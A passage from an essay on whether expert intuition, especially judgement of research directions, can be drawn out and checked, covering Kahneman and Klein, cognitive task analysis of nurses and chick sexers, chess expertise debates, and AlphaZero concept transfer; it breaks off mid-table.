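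Judgements about whether a research direction will matter in ten years clearly fail the second condition. Researchers learn the outcomes late, see few of them in a lifetime, and argue about what they mean. It is less clear whether the environment is valid. Good directions may share features that people could learn to recognise, or their success may depend mostly on accidents, such as somebody inventing the right instrument.

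The environment may even be wicked. When a famous scientist backs a research direction, students and money follow, and some of the direction's later success may come from that backing. The scientist then looks like a good judge, as the typhoid doctor did.

In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Klein disagreed about how far executives should rely on experience when they decide on mergers or investments in research and development. Klein said the environments for these decisions were not highly valid but had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, and to check them by imagining how each option might go wrong. Kahneman worried more about overconfidence and was wary of intuition about any problem that is nearly unique. New research directions usually are nearly unique, so his caution seems wiser here, particularly when the intuition belongs to someone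 with a deserved reputation for designing experiments.

### Problems with the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein admit that it can be difficult to know in advance whether an environment is valid. They give the example of Philip Tetlock, who spent about fifteen years testing experts' long-term political forecasts. The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer that such forecasting is impossible. But experts can also fail because they never learned the cues that exist. If Wen and colleagues had tested only the specialists, they might have concluded that nobody could predict which method would win.

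Conversely, people can have plenty of practice and still judge badly. Baseball scouts watched many players and could see how their careers went, but they paid too much attention to whether a player looked like an athlete. Kahneman and Klein mention the scouts but don't fully explain why their experience failed to correct them. An outsider who checked only whether the scouts had practice and could see how players turned out would have trusted their judgement.

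How people make a judgement matters too. Klein, in *When to Consult Your Intuition*, describes how Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews with recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers had formed a general impression in 15 to 20 minutes, and their predictions were nearly useless. Kahneman made them collect facts and rate six separate qualities first. They complained about switching off their intuition, so he let them add an overall intuitive rating at the end. To his surprise, this rating predicted success as well as the factual part of the interview. The same approach might work for research proposals, with reviewers rating the parts before giving an intuitive rating of the whole. Klein objects that breaking a decision into parts can distort the first impression, and says an experienced person should start with that impression.

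Recent studies mostly support the theory where it was already plausible. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 strong players each position only briefly, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* describes hospital doctors who judge quickly by intuition and then check the judgement by analysis, much as Klein's model predicts, but this again concerns how experts decide, not how often they are right. A stronger test would give similar people good feedback on one task and poor feedback on another, and neither study did that.

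### Trusting the record instead of the reasons

If nobody can tell whether the conditions hold, a judge can look at how often the expert has been right. A debater who cannot explain why a researcher likes a direction could argue that this researcher's earlier hunches usually worked out. That gives the judge a reason to trust the hunch, though it doesn't explain why the direction is promising, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can check it by counting.

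The count has to include the failures, which Holton thought Polanyi had played down. Kahneman recalls advising a former student not to repeat a famous experiment by the psychologist John Bargh, in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. She doubted the result, but Kahneman thought that she would fail to reproduce it, and that he would too, because such experiments took an artistic skill, like a director's, that Bargh had and they lacked. Later attempts to repeat studies of this kind largely discredited them, and Kahneman came to think that he had probably been wrong. He had seen many published successes but not a record of every attempt.

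An honest record also has to be long. Suppose that a researcher says which of two directions will do better, and that guessing would be right half the time. A judge wants to know whether the researcher is really right 70% of the time. The judge accepts a 5% risk of being fooled by a guesser, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a researcher who does have the skill. The number of judgements needed is approximately

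n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Rounding up gives 37 judgements, of which the researcher must get at least 24 right.

Few researchers choose that many major directions. Someone who starts a new one every two years for forty years makes 20 choices, and if each takes ten years to judge, the results of the last few arrive after retirement. Weaker skill takes far more judgements to detect, about 153 for a researcher who is right 60% of the time. A researcher who is right 90% of the time would need only 8, but hardly anyone claims to be that good.

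Researchers could build longer records by writing down predictions about other people's projects, but they would still have to wait for the results. The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent, so predicting that twenty projects will succeed counts as only one judgement if they all rely on the same idea.

Luck is a further problem when the judge hears about a researcher because of past successes. If a thousand people guessed 37 times each, about 50 would pass the test. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that some leaders are known for great successes when they merely took chances that reasonable people would have refused. In hindsight, everyone, including the leaders themselves, comes to believe that these leaders have wise instincts.

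A judge who only has to choose between two research directions can settle for weaker evidence. A researcher who is right 70% of the time is 2.3 times as likely as someone guessing at random to get exactly seven calls out of ten right. That record is some reason to trust the researcher's choice when the arguments for the two directions are otherwise equal, provided that the ten calls were about directions. Ten good calls about experiments would be much weaker evidence, because someone can be an expert at judging experiments without being one at judging directions.

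AI systems can build long records much faster than people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known winners, far more than any scientist could judge in a career. People could reasonably trust a model with a good record on new pairs of the same kind, even if it gave no reasons. Wen and colleagues' system reached its 77% accuracy by learning from outcomes alone. When they instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy stayed near chance. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor.

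But these records cover ideas that a benchmark can score soon after somebody tries them. A result that takes ten years arrives no sooner for a model than for a person. Testing a model on directions that scientists chose decades ago would not help much, because its training data probably includes how they turned out.

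## Newborn nurses and chick sexers: drawing out cues that experts do not volunteer

A judge learns nothing about the research direction itself from an expert's record of good calls, however long. Another approach is to find out what the expert is responding to and pass that on. Psychologists do this with *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues and decisions behind expert performance. Two of the best-known successes concern nurses who look after premature babies and workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, both known for judgements they couldn't explain.

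### Infections that nurses noticed first

Infection can kill a premature baby quickly, and the early signs are faint. Some experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care recognised infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 17 of these nurses. They first asked each nurse to describe, in her own words, an occasion when her judgement had made a difference to a baby. They then asked detailed questions about the same events, and the nurses reported significantly more signs of illness than they had mentioned unprompted. The final list contained 70 cues for the most common infections, 25 of which did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time. According to Kahneman and Klein, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

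The nurses could describe these cues once somebody asked about a particular baby at a particular moment, although it took a skilled interviewer to ask. Much of their knowledge had therefore gone unstated more because nobody had asked about it than because it couldn't be put into words.

### Going back over one case

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the *critical decision method*. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco developed it for their interviews with fire officers. Militello later used it in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) to question 19 nurses from three hospitals about a disease in which part of a baby's bowel dies. The disease kills 20 to 40% of the babies who develop it.

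The interviewer begins by choosing a real incident that called for skill, because people describe routine work by reciting the official procedure. Militello asked each nurse for a case in which she had correctly suspected the bowel disease. Later in the interview, Militello also asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease and one in which the nurse had missed it.

The nurse then tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to the older method this one is based on, recommends including both physical events, such as an alarm, and what the person noticed and thought. The timeline makes gaps obvious. If a nurse was calm at two o'clock and called a doctor at three, something must have changed her mind in between.

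The interviewer looks for these changes of mind and, for each one, asks what the expert saw or heard just then, what they expected to happen next, and whether they had met anything like it before. Militello found 117 such points, an average of 3.8 per incident.

The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions, such as "Would you still have called the doctor if the baby's colour had been normal?" and "Would a nurse in her first month have noticed anything?" The answers help separate the cues that mattered from details that happened to be present.

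Militello's interviews produced more than a list. Nursing textbooks gave the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones, and nearly every early sign has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone. The nurses dealt with this by looking for combinations:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made them start to suspect the disease and look for more.
- Two or more of these signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually led them to alert a doctor or senior nurse.
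- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, meant that the baby needed immediate attention.

Someone who has never worked in a hospital can follow these rules on paper, but recognising a change in a baby's colour takes some practice.

The study's 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 with one to three years in intensive care described much the same strategies. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn them. Or the interviews may have captured what every competent nurse knows and missed whatever else the best ones know. Militello did not test whether new nurses who learned the rules caught the disease earlier.

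Interviews of this kind also can't show how well a cue predicts the disease. Suppose that 5 babies in 100 develop it and that 4 of those 5 have swollen bellies. If 19 of the other 95 also have swollen bellies, a swollen belly raises the chance of disease from 5% to 17% (4 in 23). If 76 of them do, the chance stays at 5% and the sign is useless. Nurses might tell the same stories about sick babies in both cases. Militello's questions covered correct suspicions, false alarms and missed cases, but nobody remembers the many babies who had a sign, worried no one and stayed well. Somebody has to count how often each cue appears in all the babies, sick and well, to measure how well it predicts the disease.

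Other methods of cognitive task analysis have different gaps. In a *think-aloud protocol*, experts say what is going through their minds as they work. This avoids errors of memory and hindsight, because the experts speak before they know how things will turn out. But they tend to fall silent when they recognise something at once, which is when they are using the most interesting cues. And nobody can think aloud through months of deciding whether to abandon a project. In *concept mapping*, the expert and an interviewer draw the main ideas of a subject and label the lines between them, for example "causes" or "is a sign of". The map shows what the expert knows in general, but it may not show which part of that knowledge the expert used on a given day.

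### One page of instructions for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. Professional sexers therefore open the chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They sort about a thousand chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) notes that sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

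The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female in a published set of 18 pictures. He then read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a tiny lump called the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers had already put part of this into words by calling males "round" and females "pointy", but a beginner couldn't use those words without knowing which of several lumps they described.

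Biederman and Shiffrar wrote a single page of instructions. Readers first had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, then examine the swelling between or just above their ends. A male's swelling looks round and full, like a ball or watermelon. A female's is flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

To test the page, they recruited 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks and had them sort the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. The novices got 60.5% right. About half of them then read the instructions, which took roughly a minute, and scored 84% when they sorted the same pictures in a new order. The others sorted the pictures again without instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%, so the improvement did not come from seeing the pictures twice.

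Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience got only 72% of the pictures right. This doesn't show that a minute's reading is better than a career, because the pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape change. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how often each type occurs, the professionals, who never misjudged the most common types, reached 84% and the instructed novices 90%.

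The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Before the instructions, how hard novices found a picture was only weakly correlated with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. This suggests that the professionals really were using the shape of the bead, at least on these pictures, and that the rule was therefore an operative reason as well as a checkable one.

However, the researchers worked out the rule by studying the same 18 pictures they later used to test it. They did not try it on new pictures or live birds, where the improvement might have been smaller.

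The rule also leaves out what sexers spend most of their training on. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but had needed years to learn the rare types on which the usual contrast is hard to see. The extra accuracy made a large difference to earnings at one hatchery in the 1960s, which paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 99% of the time earned 64 cents per hundred chicks, whereas one who was right 95% of the time would have owed 80 cents. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that an album of labelled pictures could speed up this part of the training too, but they did not make one.

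### How much experts leave out

Like nurses and chick sexers, other experts have trouble explaining how they do their work. The educational psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues compared ways of getting trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. When the surgeons described the procedure unaided, they left out about 70% of what fuller interviews revealed. They had no reason to hide anything, and teaching is part of their job, but they had done the operation so often that they no longer noticed many of the decisions in it.

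The exact percentage depends on what counts as a complete description. Researchers usually build one by combining interviews with several experts, so a surgeon who works differently from the others also appears to have omitted something. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain entirely.

Learners benefit from being taught the steps that experts leave out. A 2013 meta-analysis of controlled studies found that training based on cognitive task analysis outperformed training whose content was chosen in other ways, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, the average person trained this way did better than about 81% of the comparison group. There were not many studies, and the benefit varied widely with the method of analysis and the setting. The studies also measured whether people learned to do a task, and a judge can follow an argument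 about a task without being able to do it.

All of this assumes the interviewer has found a real expert. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that the most skilled people may be too busy or too quiet to interview, and that organisations often confuse skill with rank. Although they drew out experts' cues for a living, they also hold, citing Polanyi, that a catalogue of facts, rules and procedures can't capture expertise completely.

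### Asking why a project died

The same interview would work on a researcher. Suppose a researcher spent four months trying to catch a language model's mistakes by asking it each question ten times and distrusting the answer if the replies disagreed. The method caught most of the mistakes in the first set of questions, but the researcher dropped it and told colleagues it wasn't going anywhere. When they asked for more detail, the researcher mentioned that someone else had a simpler method that worked nearly as well.

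An interviewer would start with the timeline. The good first result came in week 2. In week 6 the researcher tried a second set of questions, and in week 9 a third. The colleague's simpler method appeared in week 14, and the project ended in week 16. The interviewer would then ask about the moments when the researcher's opinion changed, with results such as these:

| Interviewer's question | Researcher's answer | What an outsider could check |
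|---|---|---|
| When did you first have doubts? | In week 6. I had to change the cut-off for how much disagreement was too much. | The settings used for each set of questions |
| What had you expected by then? | One cut-off that worked everywhere. | Any plan or prediction written before week 6 |
| What happened in week 9? | I changed the cut-off again and had to reword the questions as well. | The number of adjustments behind each good score |
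| What would a new student have missed? | The scores still looked fine. They just took more work each time. | Scores on a new set of questions with no adjustments |
| What if the third set had worked unchanged? | I'd have kept going. | Nothing directly |
| What if your colleague's method had failed? | I'd have stopped anyway. | The date on which the researcher stopped planning new experiments |

The researcher gave the colleague's method as the reason, but the doubts began eight weeks before the method appeared. The real reason was probably that each new set of questions needed more adjustments than the last. Someone who knows little about language models can understand this and count the adjustments. A debater could present it to a judge, and an opponent could reply that the adjustments were minor or that a single change would have made them unnecessary.

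The answers to the "what if" questions are the least reliable, because the researcher is guessing what would have happened, and people sometimes invent reasons in good faith. The dates and settings in the project's files are better evidence.

Even if the interview uncovers the reason the researcher acted on, that doesn't show the reason was good. Many methods need adjusting at first and work well later. To find out how reliable this cue is, somebody would have to count early adjustments across many projects and see which projects succeeded. Militello's other two questions also apply to research. A researcher can describe a project that looked healthy and then failed, or one that looked doomed but worked because somebody persisted. The most useful cases would be ideas that one team dropped and another finished, because they show how an abandoned project can turn out.

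### Advice that researchers volunteer

Researchers also write their own advice about choosing problems, without an interviewer, and most of it is far more general than the answers in the table. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming urged scientists to ask themselves what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if there was some way to attack it. Time travel would matter enormously, but it isn't an important problem by this definition because nobody has any idea how to begin.

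That usefully corrects people who confuse importance with grandeur. But it is a maxim in Polanyi's sense, because it helps only students who can already tell whether a line of attack is promising.

In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon compared problems on two scales, how feasible they are and how interesting. He advised beginners to choose something fairly easy, and everyone to avoid a problem that is both harder and less interesting than another one available. He also advised newcomers to spend three months choosing before committing, a rule specific enough for anyone to follow. The two scales help people discussing a choice find out whether they disagree about the difficulty or the interest, but Alon left readers to judge where a problem falls on each.

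In 2025, Neel Nanda suggested that students guess what a mentor will say before they ask, then look into any difference between the guess and the answer. This gives students quick feedback on how well they predict the mentor's opinions, and discussing the differences may bring out cues that the mentor would never have thought to mention. It is a rough version of the critical decision method, with the student as the interviewer. However, the student learns only what the mentor thinks, and the mentor may be wrong.

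In a January 2026 essay, the writer Scott Young largely agrees with Polanyi about rules and apprenticeship. He adds that students in a leading laboratory mainly pick up their adviser's emotional reactions to ideas and experiments.

Young may well be right about how people usually acquire taste, but the usual way of learning a skill is poor evidence about whether somebody could put it into words. Chick sexers also learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work, and none of the five professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram, yet a good one turned out to be possible. Biederman and Shiffrar tested whether their page helped readers, whereas Hamming, Alon and Nanda drew on their own experience and did not test whether readers chose better problems afterwards.

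### A program that interviews a researcher

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, came closer to such a test. They built a profile of one researcher's taste and let an AI system consult it while planning experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of posts without hitting them.

The profile has 54 entries, each with an opinion and the reason for it. The researcher stated 12 of them directly. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for a gap in the profile, asked about it and followed up on the answers. One entry reads, in part, "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". The researcher approved or edited every answer before it went in. The life story behind the opinions was invented to protect the researcher's privacy.

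In these interviews, the program asked about the researcher's values, identity and formative experiences, whereas Militello asked the nurses about particular babies. People describing their values tend to make general statements like those Hamming and Alon had already offered unprompted. Many researchers, including some with very different taste, would agree that they want to understand their results.

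Zhang and colleagues see it as a strength that the interviews produced statements the researcher had not thought of but was willing to endorse. Carlson also endorsed a sketch he had not drawn, but Biederman and Shiffrar then checked that sketch against pictures of chicks whose sex was known. There is no comparable way to check a statement about taste that a researcher endorses.

The AI system explored eleven lines of research twice, once with the profile and once without. The profile did not clearly improve the results. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gave extra weight to crowded rooms, the best newly trained controller scored 91.0 without the profile and 88.5 with it. The highest score, 92.4, came from the system with the profile, which added a filter to an already trained controller to stop it from steering into posts. However, the researchers picked the best of five filter settings on the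 same test they used to score the filter. In both versions, about three quarters of the system's hypotheses turned out to be false.

The profile did change what the system tried. Five of the experiments it ran with the profile adjusted the robot's behaviour while the robot was running, as the filter does, and none of the 34 it ran without the profile tried this. With the profile, the system also applied lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, the system found in seven separate lines that the program it was learning from never stepped sideways, and only then tried to address this in one of them.

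It is hard to say how much of this came from the interviews. The profile lists adjustments of this kind as one of four places to look for improvements, so a one-line instruction might have had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues did not try a version with only the 12 opinions the researcher had stated directly. A different person ran each version, and both versions already followed rules that reflected the researcher's taste, such as writing down in advance what would disprove a hypothesis. The experiment shows that statements of taste can change the direction of a research programme, but not whether the new direction is better.

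### Signs that are already there

The nurses' and chick sexers' cues were unusually easy to pass on for two reasons. The cues were present when the expert made the judgement, so an instructor could point to them, and someone could check whether the judgement was right. Laboratory tests showed whether a baby had an infection, and sexers who disagreed about a chick cut it open and looked.

Some cues about research can be checked. Anyone can count the adjustments behind a result, and later experiments may show whether the result holds up. But the case for a research direction often depends on things that don't exist yet, such as a cheaper instrument or a neighbouring field's interest in the answer. An interviewer can still ask why the researcher expects them. If the reason is that the instrument's price has halved every year for five years, a judge can check the prices and argue about whether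 the trend will continue. If the researcher just has a feeling that people will soon care about the question, the interviewer may find past cases behind the feeling by asking more, or may find nothing.

The lack of a known right answer is the more serious problem, because an interview can draw out mistaken beliefs as easily as knowledge. The typhoid doctor who infected his patients could probably have described in detail how a tongue looks before the fever starts. Tests on patients he had not touched would soon have shown that his description was worthless. A list of cues for good research directions could go uncorrected for decades because there is no known right answer to test it against.

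## Chess masters and the claim that experts stop following rules

Chess moves can be judged against a fairly reliable standard, while research directions can't. Computer programs now play far better than any person, so psychologists can use them to check how good a move is even when the player can't explain it. Psychologists and philosophers have also argued for decades about what a chess master knows.

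Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, both at the University of California, Berkeley, took one of the more extreme positions in that argument. They thought that experts normally stop using rules altogether, whereas many people assume that experts still use rules but have practised them so often that they no longer notice them. If the brothers were right, an interviewer who asks experts for their rules is usually looking for something that isn't there.

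### Five stages from novice to expert

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes how a learner gets to that point:

1. A *novice* applies rules to features that anyone can recognise. In chess, each piece has a value in points, and the novice makes any exchange that wins more points than it loses.
2. An *advanced beginner* has seen enough examples to recognise things that nobody has defined exactly, such as a weakened king's side. The advice to attack a weakened king's side now makes sense. Dreyfus calls such advice a maxim, as Polanyi did.
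3. A *competent* player notices too many things at once and copes by choosing a plan. Someone who decides to attack the king ignores losses elsewhere on the board, and feels a mistake "in the pit of the stomach".
4. A *proficient* player, in chess a master, sees immediately that the position calls for an attack but still has to work out how to carry it out.
5. An *expert*, in chess a grandmaster, sees both the goal and the move.

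Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add mastery as a sixth stage.

On Stuart Dreyfus's account, experience sorts past situations into finer and finer groups, each with its own response. He cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. He concludes that an expert normally doesn't calculate, solve problems or even think.

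Engineers were building *expert systems*, computer programs made of rules collected from specialists such as doctors. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare these engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro what piety was and refused to accept an example in place of a rule. The brothers argue that experts questioned this way fall back on the rules they learned as beginners, so the engineers collect rules that the experts remember but no longer use.

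Experts who recite beginners' rules may have more to say, as the neonatal nurses did once interviewers asked about particular babies. And someone who can't state a rule under any questioning may still behave in a way that a rule describes. English speakers say "a small green box" and not "a green small box". Most have never heard the rule that size comes before colour, but a linguist can state it. Likewise, a researcher who can only offer "work on important problems" may be responding to features of a project that somebody else could identify.

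### Playing chess while adding numbers

To show how little experts depend on analysis, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. As he played, Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second. According to Stuart Dreyfus, Kaplan "more than held his own".

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the brothers do not say how much stronger Kaplan was than his opponent or how he played when he was not adding numbers. Suppose he normally won nine games in ten against this opponent and won six in ten while adding. He would still have won most games, but adding would have made his play much worse. His opponent also had only five seconds a move, so neither player could analyse much. The games show at most that a master can play fast chess with little attention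 to spare, and they are little evidence of how masters play when they have time.

Better-controlled experiments suggest the opposite. When Robbins and colleagues gave players a second task that occupied the part of working memory that directs attention, they chose substantially worse moves. Those positions required exact calculation, so the brothers could reply that Kaplan won through a general feel for strategy. Gobet and Chassy, both chess masters, doubt this because nearly every game between masters has moments when exact calculation matters.

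### Chunks and templates

Kahneman and Klein took their view of intuition as recognition from Herbert Simon, who developed a rival account with William Chase in 1973. A master who looks at a position from a real game for five seconds can put almost all the pieces back from memory. When the pieces are placed at random, masters lose most of their advantage over beginners, so they don't simply have better memories. They see familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called *chunks*, rather than the separate pieces a beginner sees.

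Some chunks bring a possible move to mind. A player may have slowly worked out that a bishop sacrifice is worth considering when the pawns around the king are arranged in a certain way. The next time that arrangement appears, the player remembers the sacrifice at once, and the memory looks like a flash of insight.

Even beginners use chunks. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of university students new to chess. Their accuracy in rebuilding real positions explained 35% of the variation in their ratings.

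The Dreyfus brothers objected that a position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that chunks are too small to represent the whole position. They thought an expert stores the position as "an unanalyzable whole". Gobet and Simon later improved the theory by adding *templates*, large chunks with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For example, a template might cover a typical position from one opening, with slots for a few pawns that can stand on different squares.

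Gobet and Simon built much of this theory into a computer program called CHREST, which moves a simulated eye around positions from masters' games and learns chunks without anyone choosing them. The program takes eight seconds to add a new chunk to its memory but only a quarter of a second to fill a slot in a template, so it can take in a familiar position quickly. Its eye rests on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. The program also reproduces a small advantage that masters keep even when the pieces are placed at random. A random position has no familiar whole but may contain a few familiar fragments by chance, so this advantage is hard to explain if experts see only wholes.

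A related program, CHUMP, chooses moves by a vote among the chunks it recognises, so it can pick a move even when they suggest different ones. It did better in positions that called for general judgement than in those that called for calculation. But it couldn't look ahead, and its overall play was weak.

Neural networks have since made play by pure recognition much stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, even though the deeper layers produced its better play.

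Chess intuition can therefore come from a mechanism that people can build and inspect, but that doesn't mean anyone can put the intuition into words. A complete list of a master's chunks would be useless as an argument because, if the master knows 50,000 of them, reading them out at one a minute would take more than 800 hours. But a judge deciding about a single position would need only the few chunks that apply to it, and a debater might be able to describe those.

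Gobet and Chassy also suggest that chunks become linked to emotions, so that a pattern that has often meant trouble makes the player uneasy before they have analysed anything. This would explain how a supervisor can sense that something is wrong with a project without being able to say why. But it is the most speculative part of their theory, and they have not built it into a program.

### Where the five stages fit badly

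Gobet and Chassy also object that experts in physics think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the brothers expected thinking to become more concrete with experience. They add that people can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, so it is unclear which of the five stages they are at.

The brothers had also predicted that programs that search through possible moves would never reach expert level at chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, a program of this kind, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. This refutes the prediction, but it doesn't show that human experts secretly follow rules, because Deep Blue examined far more moves than a person can.

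Computer analysis has also shown that grandmasters' intuitions can be poor. Textbooks treat the ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary. But when Jansen compared human play with a database of perfect play, world-class grandmasters took on average four times as long as necessary to win, and in many cases would only have drawn. Experts may think a position is simple because textbooks present it that way.

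### Do experts choose better moves when they think?

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, some of them world-class, to think aloud while choosing a move. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, points out that the player looks ahead in every one of the standard records, even those for a position so ordinary that several players said it reminded them of ones they knew.

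Strong players get a lot from a first look. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within 10 seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Another study found that results in speed chess (about 5 seconds a move) share 81% of their variance with ratings from standard games (about 180 seconds a move). The best slow players are therefore mostly the best fast players too, but they may still play worse moves at speed, since everyone could get worse by a similar amount.

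To test whether further thought improves a move, Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players up to five minutes on a position and compared the first move each player proposed with the one they finally chose. Stronger players proposed better moves from the start, but in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on their first idea. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) uses the experiment to argue against relying on first impressions. The players had spent some time looking at the position before proposing a move, so the experiment may underestimate how much thinking adds to pure intuition.

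Larger studies have had similar results. Silicon Canals reports that across about 200 million online moves, players did better when they had more time to decide, and masters sometimes gained more from the extra time than less experienced players. In a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, including seven world champions, serious time pressure made blunders more likely. If experts no longer relied on analysis, extra time should have helped them less than it helped beginners.

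Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, call this criticism a caricature. They point to the section on "deliberative rationality" in the Dreyfus brothers' 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, which says that a master sometimes senses an opportunity, examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions by intuition. The master is putting "calculation in the service of intuition". In an abstract on medical expertise, Hubert Dreyfus similarly says that experts deliberate to improve their intuition, not to replace it.

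Gobet replies that the brothers contradict themselves, because the same book says that consciously calculating makes an expert regress to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent player. He seems right about the book, but the more moderate view is worth keeping because it is a good description of how strong players combine looking ahead with judgement.

Chess also suggests that an explicit argument can usually justify only part of an expert's judgement. A player can state a line of moves, and a weaker player can check each step. But the line usually stops well before checkmate, in a position that the stronger player simply considers good. Unless that position is an obvious win, the weaker player has to take the judgement on trust. Arguments for research directions are often similar. A researcher can explain that if a small experiment works, the team can try a larger one, and that if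 this works too, they will have a new method. But the argument ends with a claim that the method would matter, which colleagues may also have to take on trust.

In a 1982 paper, Stuart Dreyfus warned against assuming that people in other fields look ahead as chess players do. A future chess position is as complete and meaningful to a master as the one on the board. A researcher can't picture a field two years from now in anything like that detail. Still, Klein's fire commander imagined several rescues before choosing one, so people outside chess do look ahead, though perhaps not as far.

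The philosopher Barbara Montero disagrees more fundamentally with the Dreyfus brothers. She holds that experts often think about what they are doing as they do it, and that this need not harm their performance. *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* contrasts her view with Hubert Dreyfus's. Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, discusses an argument by Montero and C. D. A. Evans that even intuitive chess moves are rational because the player can justify them.

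If so, a debater would have plenty to say about an intuitive judgement. But players who can justify a move afterwards may not have chosen it for that reason. Gobet thinks both sides go too far, and that players combine intuition with deliberate search.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. It can't explain its moves, and it had no teacher whose rules it could have forgotten. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found in 2022 that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

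They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers, v. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a worse one. The researchers searched for a v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

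at every step t. The concept is then at least as present throughout the good line as in the bad one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Many lists of numbers may meet these conditions, so the method favours one with few entries other than zero.

Most of what this search found was useless or already familiar, and the researchers filtered it in three ways:

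- They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the concepts probably came from late in training.
- They checked that another AI system could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
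- They kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Only about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive the last two filters.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts that the others did not see. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them.

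| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
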